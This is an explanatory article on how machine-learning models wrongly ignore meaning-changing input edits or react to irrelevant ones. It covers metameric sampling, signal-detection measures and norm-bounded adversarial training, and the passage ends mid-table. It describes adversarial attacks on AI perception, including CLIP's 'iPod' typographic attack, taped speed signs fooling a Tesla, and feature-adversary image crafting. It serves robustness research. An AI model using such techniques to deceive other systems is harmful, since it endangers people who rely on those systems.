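# Ignoring irrelevant input changes while noticing the ones that matter

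## What it means for a model to ignore or notice a change

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Many changes to the input, like different lighting, camera noise or a rephrased question, do not affect the right answer, so developers train models to give the same output despite them. Other changes do alter the right answer, and they can be as small as one word in a contract or one digit on a sign. A model trained hard to ignore the harmless changes may ignore these too.

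In 2021 OpenAI tested its image-recognition model CLIP on a picture of an apple with a handwritten note that read "iPod". CLIP identified it as an iPod, The Decoder reported. The object was still an apple, so the model should have ignored the added note.

A small change to an image can also be one that a model needs to notice. If a highway department replaces a 35 mph sign with an 85 mph sign, nearly everything in a car's camera view stays the same, but a car that still reads 35 has missed the part that matters. Technicians at the security firm McAfee put black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read 85 and sped up, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The tape would not have affected a camera system that ignored the first digit, but that system also couldn't have distinguished a 35 sign from an 85 sign.

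### Irrelevant changes and meaning-changing edits

Write x for an input, x′ for the same input after an edit, and f for the model. The model shows invariance to the edit when f(x′) = f(x), and sensitivity to it when f(x′) ≠ f(x). Neither is good or bad in itself. To judge them one needs a standard that fixes the correct answer for any input, and Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call that standard the oracle, o. In practice it is usually human judgement. An edit is an irrelevant change if o(x′) = o(x) and a meaning-changing edit if o(x′) ≠ o(x). (Jacobsen and colleagues use the words "nuisance" and "semantic" for the two.)

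Four outcomes follow, two of them errors:

| | Irrelevant change | Meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer stays the same | Correctly ignored | Miss |
| Model's answer changes | False alarm | Noticed |

A model can notice an edit without getting the new answer right, as when a sign changes from 35 to 85 and a car switches from 35 to 55. Some edits also fall outside the table because they leave no correct answer, such as scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives its oracle a separate "garbage class" for such inputs and does not count these edits as changes of meaning.

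Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the question. If the word on the apple's note changes from "iPod" to "pizza", the correct answer to "What fruit is this?" stays the same, but the correct answer to "What does the note say?" changes. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives the example of a 6 that becomes a 9 when it is turned upside down. The same rotation makes no difference if the question is whether the digit is in ink or pencil. So it makes little sense to ask for a model that ignores rotation or notes without first specifying what the model is for.

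Even within one task, two edits can look almost alike although only one can change the correct answers. In Dong and Qin's work, a neural network has to predict which cables belong to a minimum spanning tree. Given a set of towns and the price of each possible cable between them, this tree is the cheapest selection of cables that connects every town. If a second group of towns is attached by a single cable, no loop can pass through that cable, so none of the original cables becomes redundant and every original answer provably stays the same. Adding a second cable between the groups creates a loop. The tree leaves out the most expensive cable in that loop, which may be one of the originals.

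Dong and Qin picked this task because a theorem and a simple algorithm can serve as the oracle. Most fields lack such an oracle. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models cope with reworded questions, counts an edit as irrelevant when the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost. Three expert annotators checked samples of the riskier edits, such as typos and deleted words, by hand. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered test questions, used a language model to judge whether the two versions in each of 313 pairs meant the same. Formatting changes scored 1.00 for preserved meaning, word-level edits scored 0.74, and a control group of deliberately content-changing edits scored 0.15. The lower score for word-level edits matters because, if an edit classed as harmless did change the meaning, a model that rightly changes its answer is counted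 as raising a false alarm.

Sometimes the oracle is in dispute. Fortune (2020) reported that Mobileye, which made the camera technology in the Tesla test, replied that the same alteration can fool people. On that view, the tape had come close to changing the sign's meaning.

### How a model comes to ignore a change

Some invariance comes from a network's architecture. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and many layers discard information. Subsampling keeps only some of the values in an image, and ReLU, a common operation, replaces every negative number with zero. Jacobsen and colleagues note that both can give different inputs identical internal values. Later layers then can't distinguish those inputs.

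In augmentation, developers add altered copies of each training example, such as cropped, recoloured or reworded versions, and keep the original label on every copy so that the model learns to disregard the alteration. This assumes that the oracle would give the copy the same label as the original. The assumption is safe for rotated photographs of cats, but a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so keeping its label teaches the model to read some 9s as 6s.

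Adversarial training goes looking for the worst alteration it can find. For each training example an algorithm searches nearby inputs for a change that makes the model err, and training then corrects the model on that input. "Nearby" needs a number. A norm bound, written ε, limits the size of the change by a simple numerical distance: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. One such distance counts the pixels that differ, and another takes the largest change to any single pixel. Following Tramèr and colleagues, the quantity that this kind of training tries to reduce is

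average over examples (x, y) of the maximum, over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

where y is the correct label of x, Δ is the change, and the square bracket equals 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. The label y stays fixed for every change inside the bound. The formula therefore treats all of them as irrelevant, whatever a person would say. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A bound loose enough to admit those 20 pixels tells the model to go on answering "3".

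The loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise, also affects which changes a model ignores. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which improves as the model gives the right label a higher probability. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this doesn't push a network to use everything that distinguishes the classes. For example, if fur texture is enough to separate the cats from the dogs in a training set, the network can do well without using shape. Developers can also train for invariance directly by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as the predictions for the original and edited inputs diverge.

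Research on these problems often uses CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the numbers for a picture close to those for its caption. To classify a picture, a user supplies candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose numbers point in the direction most similar to the picture's (UCLA Deep Vision, 2024). In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers*, Conti (2025) calls the assumption that the categories are known in advance a "closed world". If the only labels are "apple" and "iPod", CLIP cannot output "an apple with a misleading note on it". OpenAI calls this kind of misleading writing a typographic attack.

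A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. Its builders align a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, with a language model so that pieces of the image and words of the prompt form one sequence. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same arrangement in video models. Because the prompt comes with the image, a user can ask the same VLM to name the fruit or to read the note, so which changes are irrelevant depends on the prompt.

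### Counting both kinds of error

A fair test needs pairs of original and edited inputs, some with irrelevant edits and some with edits that change the meaning. The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant-edit pairs on which the model's answer changes. The miss rate is the share of meaning-changing pairs on which the answer stays the same. Because each rate is calculated only from its own kind of pair, both can be estimated from a test with a thousand paraphrases and ten altered facts, though the miss rate will be rough.

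Models that produce graded scores allow a finer measurement. CLIP gives every pair of image and caption a similarity score. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how much that score changes when the caption is paraphrased, and counts how often the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that ranked the captions at random would score the true one higher half the time.

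Many studies measure only the first kind of error, so a very poor model can do well on them. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a false-alarm rate of zero on any set of irrelevant changes, because no paraphrase, smudge or change of lighting alters its output. But its miss rate is 100%, because it never responds to the changes that matter either. Psychologists know this problem from memory experiments. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, imagines a participant who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The participant gets a perfect score but may remember nothing, so the test also needs faces that were not in the first set.

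An ordinary accuracy test would expose the constant model, which gets most inputs wrong, but would miss a more selective failure. Dong and Qin describe a network that solves every unedited graph correctly but ignores anything attached to the graph. This network passes both the accuracy test and the invariance test, yet is wrong whenever an attachment changes the answer. Earlier work on language had paired edits that should change an answer with edits that should not, and Niu and Bansal called a model's failure to respond to the first kind "over-stability".

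### Moving the threshold or telling the changes apart

With two error rates, a drop in one is hard to interpret alone. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, separates two explanations for the drop. It supposes that each trial produces internal evidence and that the observer responds when this evidence exceeds a threshold. For edits, the evidence is how strongly an edit pushes the model towards a different answer. Irrelevant edits produce values spread around a low average, and meaning-changing edits produce values spread around a higher one, but the two spreads overlap.

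A model can lower its false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, so that only a very strong push alters its answer. It will then miss more meaning-changing edits, because some of them push only weakly. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) state in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms together is to reduce the overlap between the two spreads. Here, that means making the model's internal representations of the two kinds of change more different. Training sets a classifier's threshold implicitly, by how heavily it penalizes a changed answer.

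The usual measure of separation is d′ (read "d-prime"). If H is the hit rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the model responds equally often to both kinds of change, so it does not distinguish them. Another measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives the threshold's distance from the neutral point midway between the two spreads. A positive c means that the model tends to keep its answer. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but "discrimination" is less confusing here, because a model that changes its answer whenever the input changes is highly sensitive in the sense defined above and may still have a d′ of 0.

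The following figures are invented. Three models each face 100 pairs with an irrelevant change and 100 pairs with a meaning-changing edit.

| Invented model | False alarms | Misses | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.30 |

For A, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, so d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. For B, d′ = −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80, and for C, d′ = 1.28 + 1.88 = 3.16.

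Almost all of B's reduction in false alarms comes from responding less, though a test of irrelevant changes alone would make it look ten times better than A. If A's threshold rose until only 2 false alarms remained, with d′ still at 1.68, its misses would climb from 20 to about 64. B has 60, and with only 100 pairs of each kind, the remaining difference in d′ is well within chance. A higher threshold alone would not explain C's results. Raising A's threshold until it had 3 false alarms would leave it with about 58 misses, and C has 10.

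B might be the right choice where false alarms do much harm and misses little, but it would be a mistake to report it as a model that has learned what to ignore. Moving the threshold can also be useful. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who disagreed over the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. Once this was discovered, the radiologists were told to examine all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

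Real models do differ in threshold alone. Chakraborty and colleagues took short videos of someone throwing or kicking something, cut the moment of contact out of half of them, and asked models whether a frame showing that moment had appeared in the clip. Across 60 clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for 83% of clips with the frame and 67% of clips without it. Qwen2.5-72B answered "yes" for 57% and 37%. Neither model was much good at detecting the frame, with accuracy of 58% and 60% and a d′ of 0.51 for both. Their c values were −0.70 and +0.08, so Gemini leaned heavily towards "yes".

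The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) therefore replaces each rate x/n, x responses in n trials, with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). For the model that never changes its answer, this makes both rates 0.5/101 on 100 pairs of each kind, so d′ is 0, as it should be. More seriously, d′ is independent of the threshold only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this on language models judging the correctness of answers and found clearly unequal widths in every model. A small gap in d′ between a cautious model and a responsive one is therefore weak evidence of a difference in sensitivity. Where graded scores are available, researchers can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and use the area under the curve, which does not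 require the spreads to have a particular shape.

The choice of edits matters at least as much as the formula. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can tell true claims about a location from false ones, computes d′ separately for each distance between the false place and the true one, because a model that catches an error of many kilometres may miss one of a few hundred metres. The kind of edit matters as well as its size. Dong and Qin trained a network to ignore harmless attachments to small graphs, then tested it on two edits that change the meaning. The first lowered the price of an existing cable, and the network responded to it on about 99.5% of pairs both before and after the training. The second was the two-cable attachment, which resembles what the network had learned to ignore. The training objective that reduced false alarms the most, from 2.91% to 0.52%, also raised misses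 on this second edit from 2.4% to 34.0%, while accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed.

With those rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 3.9 before the training and 3.0 after it. The comparison is rough, because a false alarm in this experiment is a change to any original cable, while a miss concerns one particular cable. Even so, if the training had only raised the threshold, the model would have missed about 10% of the two-cable attachments, and it missed more than three times that many.

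## Inputs whose meaning changes while the model's output does not

Dong and Qin found misses by choosing an edit in advance and checking whether the network responded to it, which works only for edits somebody has thought of. To find misses without choosing an edit first, one can hold the output fixed and look for the inputs that produce it. If they include pictures of quite different things, the model has a blind spot. Jacobsen and colleagues took this approach in 2018. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, credit them with first pointing out that classifiers can be under-sensitive in this way.

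### Pre-images

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. Jacobsen and colleagues define it at three points in a network. For an input x,

- the layer pre-image contains every x′ that gives layer i the same values, Fᵢ(x′) = Fᵢ(x);
- the logit pre-image contains every x′ with the same logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, F(x′) = F(x);
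- the decision pre-image contains every x′ with the same top-scoring class, D(x′) = D(x).

Inputs that agree at one layer agree at all later ones, so each set in the list lies inside the next.

A classifier should put every cat picture into the same decision pre-image, so a large pre-image is fine unless it also contains dog pictures. A dog picture in the logit pre-image of a cat picture is worse, because the network then gives both the same probability for every class, and no confidence threshold could separate them.

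Suppose a network gives identical scores to a photo of a cat and to an altered picture, m, that plainly shows a dog. Compared with the cat photo, m is an invariance-based adversarial example, because the correct answer changed but the network's answer did not. Compared with an ordinary dog photo that the network classifies correctly, m is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, because the correct answer is the same for both pictures but the network's answer differs. The name for this single error therefore depends on the reference input. The choice of reference matters more when there is a limit on how far m can be from it, because m may be within the limit for the dog photo and far outside it for the cat photo. Tramèr and colleagues later studied the case where even a small change to the original changes its meaning, and had people label the altered digits.

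### A network that runs backwards

In an ordinary network, we can't list a pre-image exactly because the layers discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that discards no information until its last step. A simple invertible layer splits its input into two halves, u and v, and outputs u and v + g(u), where g can be arbitrarily complicated. To undo the layer, we compute g(u) again and subtract it from the second output. A stack of these layers turns d numbers into d numbers, and the input can be recovered from the output.

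The classifier uses its first output numbers, z_s, as scores, one for each class, and doesn't use the rest, z_n, to choose a class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, 149,528 output numbers go unused. The network was still about as accurate as common baselines on both ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

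To see what the unused numbers contain, the researchers combined two images, a and b:

1. Run a forward and keep its class scores, z_s.
2. Run b forward and keep its unused variables, z_n.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards: x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of a, z_n of b).

The network gives x_met the same scores as a by construction. If z_n held only irrelevant details such as lighting or handwriting style, x_met would show the object from a in the style of b. The method's name, metameric sampling, comes from research on perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes identically. *MAME* (2025), a method for finding metamers with the help of human feedback, gives the classic example of lights that look identical to people despite having different mixtures of wavelengths.

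The first test used two spheres in 100-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 10. The network had to classify points by which sphere they lay on, so the geometry determined the correct label. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet metameric sampling found directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained afterwards on z_n, the values inside the network that its decision ignored, did not have this weakness. This means z_n still contained the information about the radius.

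On MNIST and ImageNet, the composite pictures looked like b, so the unused variables determined what a person would see. The researchers could make a picture of almost anything produce the same scores as almost any other image. On ImageNet, all 1,000 scores stayed the same while the object in the picture changed.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that common invertible networks can stop being invertible in a computer's finite arithmetic, because small rounding errors grow enormously when the network is run backwards. A careful user would run each composite forward again and check that its scores still match.

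The failure might also have been specific to invertible networks, so Jacobsen and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152, a standard image classifier. Because this network cannot be run backwards, they used gradient search to adjust one image until its logits matched another image's, and found the same kind of failure. This is weaker evidence than the result from the invertible network. Other researchers already knew the attack as "feature adversaries". The adjusted image could also be called an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example if it is compared with the image it started from.

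Balasubramanian and colleagues give a better reason to think of these errors as excessive invariance. Their algorithm changes a source photo, such as one of a goose, step by step into something close to a target photo, such as one of a terrier. At every step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the network's confidence in "goose" changes fastest, and removes that component from the move. The remaining move brings the picture closer to the terrier but leaves the confidence almost unchanged, and a small correction restores any confidence lost. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from their targets by a root-mean-square distance of only 0.008, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so to a person they look like the target photos.

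These pictures, too, are sensitivity-based adversarial examples when one starts from the terrier, but the walk also connects them to the goose. The network stays confident of the source class when the source photo and the final picture are blended in any proportion, with an average confidence of 0.96 across the blends. With standard targeted attacks, confidence falls almost to zero between the attacked image and a real photo of the target class. So the network's "goose" region extends to terriers, meerkats and apparently any other class, and the errors are not just isolated pockets.

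### Why cross-entropy permits it

Jacobsen and colleagues use mutual information to make precise their argument that cross-entropy lets a network stop at any sufficient clue. I(y; z) is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing, so its two groups of variables together hold everything that the input x reveals about the label:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

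Cross-entropy training raises the first term. The second term measures only what z_n adds about the class once z_s is known, so it can be zero even when z_n contains a lot of information about the class.

The shiftMNIST dataset demonstrates this problem. In one version, each training image contains an extra pixel whose position reveals the digit, and the test images lack it. If the ten digits are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the pixel supplies all of them. A network that reads only the pixel therefore gets a perfect training score with I(y; z_s) = 3.32, and the shape of the digit can sit unused in z_n. Without the pixel, that network's class scores are useless, although the digit is still legible. Networks trained with cross-entropy, including standard ResNets, made no errors on the training images but had error rates of up to 87% on the test images,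 where random guessing would give 90%.

A remedy follows from writing the same identity the other way round:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

If training drives I(y; z_n) to zero, the class scores have to carry everything. The independence cross-entropy loss tries to bring this about with a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which predicts the label from z_n. The two are opponents in training:

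minimise over the network, maximise over the nuisance classifier: −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, and q is the probability that the nuisance classifier gives it. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second trains the nuisance classifier to find class information in z_n and the network to remove it. In practice, the objective includes another term that steadies training and helps separate z_s from z_n.

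They also prove a theorem about data that differ from the training data, as the shiftMNIST test images do. Write I′ for information measured on the shifted data. The theorem assumes that

- training has succeeded completely, so I(y; z_n) = 0;
- the shift does not make the unused variables more informative, so I′(y; z_n) ≤ I(y; z_n);
- knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative, so I′(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I′(y; z_s).

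The first two assumptions make I′(y; z_n) zero, so I′(y; x) = I′(y; z_s | z_n). By the third assumption, this is at most I′(y; z_s). Because z_s is computed from x, it cannot contain more information about y than x does, so I′(y; x) = I′(y; z_s). The class scores therefore still contain all the information about the label that is in the shifted input.

Each assumption can fail. The nuisance classifier gives only a lower bound on I(y; z_n), so class information may remain in z_n even if the classifier finds none. The third assumption excludes clues that work only in combination, as when a label depends on whether two switches are in the same position. The theorem is also about information, not the accuracy that users care about. The scores may contain the shape of the digit while the decision rule, which picks the highest score, still follows the missing pixel.

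On ordinary MNIST test images, the new loss gave about the same error as cross-entropy. After cross-entropy training, a classifier given only the "unused" variables did better than the network's own class scores, but it did poorly after training with the new loss. Metameric samples now kept the digit's identity and varied only in style. On shiftMNIST, errors fell by up to almost 38% in the version with the extra pixel and by around 28% in the version where background textures revealed the digit, but the network still misclassified many digits that any person could read.

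Photographs are also a much harder problem than digits. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a network's goose region extends towards every class they tried. They point out that if it extended only towards terriers, developers could train the network harder on telling geese from terriers. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs to train on.

### Testing a network's equivalents on people

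Many neuroscientists use neural networks as models of human sight and hearing, and a good model should ignore what people ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. Then they asked people to sort the resulting "model metamers" into 16 categories.

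People recognized metamers from early stages well, because these looked much like the originals. Their recognition fell for metamers from later stages and was near chance by the last stages of all ten standard vision networks, though the networks classified the metamers as easily as the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, where people had to pick out a word from 793 possibilities.

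Noise that a network treats as a dog is not strictly a miss in the sense used here, because noise has no correct class. The composites of Jacobsen and colleagues do count as misses, because they show a recognisable object from a different class than the network's output. The metamers show what the pre-image contains when nobody steers the image towards a chosen class.

These results also cast some doubt on cross-entropy as the whole explanation. Feather and colleagues found the same decline in self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels by giving similar representations to different crops of one image. The argument about sufficient clues may still apply, since any detail that distinguishes one training image from the others would be enough, but then the fault is not specific to classification. A preference for texture over shape does not explain the results either, because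 training on images with altered textures, which pushes networks towards shape, made the metamers no easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every vision network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. However, a network's resistance to adversarial examples did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were about equally resistant, but one had far more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

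Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a looser kind of pre-image, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from noise and raising the network's confidence step by step, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in. For a standard network and images made of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photos of one class. The gap partly reflects the method, because noise already varies in nearly every direction and only slight changes are needed for a fragile network to classify it confidently. But the resulting images do belong to the set, and almost all look like noise to a person. In the most robust networks, the estimate fell to about 250, and some samples became recognisable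 for a few classes, such as horse and deer.

Both studies suggest that adversarial training makes a network's pre-images more human-like. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across triangles formed by a source photo and two of its blind-spot images, adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's average from 0.56 to 0.83, so the network kept its answer over more of the space between different objects. For DeiT-S, a small transformer, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The findings are compatible because metamers that start from noise sample a pre-image in no particular direction, while the triangles lie in directions chosen to lead to other classes. A training method can therefore make the metamers more human-like and still raise the network's confidence across the triangles.

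Much of what a network wrongly ignores seems to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, which mostly failed on the same ones as people did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by making a single image match several networks at once. Late-stage metamers became recognisable again when they matched four convolutional networks, but not when they matched four standard transformers. The paper measured recognition by having other models classify the images, so the result has yet to be confirmed with people.

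People also perceive many physically different images as the same. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a system that builds new pictures from the blurred periphery of a scene and the few spots where a viewer's eyes rested. Viewers asked to answer "same" or "different" judged some of these pictures to be the same as the original. Ignoring large physical changes is therefore a normal part of good vision, and the complaint against the networks is that they ignore changes that people notice.

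### Whether such inputs occur in practice

One objection is that nobody will ever show a deployed model carefully adjusted noise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier experiments, including those of Feather and colleagues, saying that the generated images looked unnatural and that people's answers to them were nearly random. The objection also applies to metameric sampling, because its composites follow the distribution of real images only if z_s and z_n are statistically independent, and after cross-entropy training they are not.

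The objection is fair for the noise images, which reveal something about how a network works but very little about how often it will fail. It is weaker for shiftMNIST, whose test digits are ordinary except that they lack a clue present in training. Real training sets also contain accidental clues, such as a background that usually appears with one class.

The best evidence comes from unaltered photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but that a second image encoder, trained without captions, encodes very differently. The similarity had to be above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for the other encoder, where 1 means that the encodings point in the same direction. The researchers wrote simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. In a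 related test, an original CLIP model matched both pictures to their captions in only 19.3% of pairs, and a much larger related model with about 5 billion parameters did so in 33.3%.

A similarity of 0.95 means that CLIP gives the two images in a pair close but different encodings, and the small difference may preserve some of the missing detail. *un²CLIP* (2025) showed that further training can make CLIP better at telling such images apart. The researchers chose pairs that CLIP fails to separate, so the scores don't measure how often a user's photos would cause the same problem.

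## Why one limit on input changes cannot prevent both errors

Metameric sampling makes composite pictures that can lie very far from the image whose scores they share, whereas adversarial training deals only with changes inside a norm bound ε. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no value of ε is guaranteed to stop false alarms without causing misses as long as the distance measure it uses does not match human judgement.

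### Two definitions with the same bound

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* that someone has designed so that f(x*) ≠ o(x*). Checking this requires the oracle's answer for every altered input, which usually means asking people. Researchers avoid the expense by limiting the size of the change and assuming that no change within the limit affects the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of bounded example, both starting from an input x that the model classifies correctly:

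- an ε-bounded sensitivity-based adversarial example is an x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example is an x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x), where x* still belongs to some class.

The sensitivity definition doesn't mention the oracle. That is harmless if the assumption holds, because every change of answer within ε is then a false alarm, and misses can occur only beyond ε. If the assumption fails, the definition counts a model as fooled even when it correctly changes its answer. The robust error, which adversarial training is meant to reduce, has the same flaw because it keeps the original label throughout the bound. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes definitions that use the true label of the altered input from definitions that use the model's earlier answer. The two kinds of definition agree when the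 altered image looks the same to people and the model was right about the original.

The argument also needs a precise meaning for "disagrees with human judgement". A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. For all inputs x, p and q,

dist(x, p) < dist(x, q) whenever o(p) = o(x) and o(q) ≠ o(x).

Any other distance is misaligned, as simple distances between photographs clearly are. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered a photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One alteration removed the ball, which changed the correct label to "strawberry", and had a Euclidean size of 23.2. The other was nearly invisible but slightly larger, at 24.3.

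Finally, ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that o(x + Δ) is a class other than o(x).

### An example with two features

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. The input x = (0.2, 0) then has a positive label. If we measure changes by Euclidean distance, the boundary between the labels is 0.2 away, so ε*(x) is 0.2, or strictly speaking slightly more.

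| Altered input | Distance from x | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | Positive, as before |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | Negative |

A bound of 0.15 includes neither altered input, so a model can keep its answer everywhere within the bound and still raise a false alarm on (0.2, 0.5). The rule "take the sign of x₁ − 0.5x₂" does this. Its boundary lies about 0.18 from x, just outside the bound, but at (0.2, 0.5) the formula gives 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the output is "negative".

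A bound of 0.5 includes both altered inputs. A model that keeps its answer throughout this larger region gets (0.2, 0.5) right but calls (−0.1, 0) positive, which is a miss. A compromise of 0.4 is worse than either bound, because it still forces the miss and does not cover (0.2, 0.5). No ε can cover (0.2, 0.5) and exclude (−0.1, 0), because it would have to be both at least 0.5 and less than 0.3.

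If a distance is misaligned at an input x, then some input p has the same label as x, some input q has a different label, and q is no farther from x than p is. A bound that includes p also includes q, so a model that must keep its label the same within the bound will miss the change to q. If the bound is small enough to exclude q, it also excludes p and doesn't prevent the model from wrongly changing its label there.

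A bound that is too large guarantees an error, but a model trained with a small bound will not necessarily raise false alarms. For example, the rule "take the sign of x₁" satisfies the 0.15 bound at x and labels both altered inputs correctly. Real training also uses many examples, and one of them might be close enough to (0.2, 0.5) for the bound around it to cover that point.

### What a perfectly aligned distance would require

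One remedy is to use an aligned distance, but constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 4 by showing how to turn either one into the other.

With an aligned distance, a classifier could keep one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. This rule would always be right because, by the definition of alignment, the example from the input's own class is closer than all the others. Ten labelled images, one per digit, would therefore be enough to classify every handwritten digit correctly.

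Suppose we have a perfect classifier f, and let dist(x, x′) be 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Every input is then at distance 0 from inputs in its own class and 1 from all others, so the distance is aligned. Any bound below 1 would include exactly the inputs that share x's label, and a model that kept its answer the same within the bound would make neither error. But computing this distance requires f, which already classifies every input correctly, so we would not need to train the model.

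Alignment is a very strict standard, though. A distance that uses only x₁ puts (0.2, 0.5) at distance 0 from x and (−0.1, 0) at distance 0.3, so a bound of 0.15 handles both correctly. It is still misaligned, because (0.9, 0) has the same label as x but is 0.7 away. No norm is aligned if two classes meet at a boundary, because an input beside the boundary is closer to its neighbours across it than to most of its own class. The lemma therefore rules out a perfect distance, but not one that is much better than counting pixels.

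### Why an overly robust model can pass its tests

If a bound is too large, we might expect the resulting misses to lower a model's test score. Tramèr and colleagues use a small invented task to explain why they may not. The task begins with a hidden value z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input then has these features:

- x₁ = z/2, and the correct label is always the sign of x₁;
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise;
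- d further features each follow a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ agrees with the label only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove odd inputs, which can make an incidental feature look informative. In the model, the cleaned dataset has k = 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ agrees with the correct label (1 + 1/1.1)/2 of the time, or about 95%. A small share δ of the dataset's labels are wrong.

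The size of a change is the largest alteration to any one feature. Because x₂ is ±1, no change of 0.99 or less can reverse its sign. The true feature, x₁, is ±0.5, so a change of 0.6 can reverse the correct label. The following table compares two rules with δ set to 1%. The first three percentage columns use the dataset's original labels, as robust error does, and the last uses the correct label of the altered input. Each figure is calculated for the worst change of the stated size.

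| Rule | No change | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle, up to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0% |

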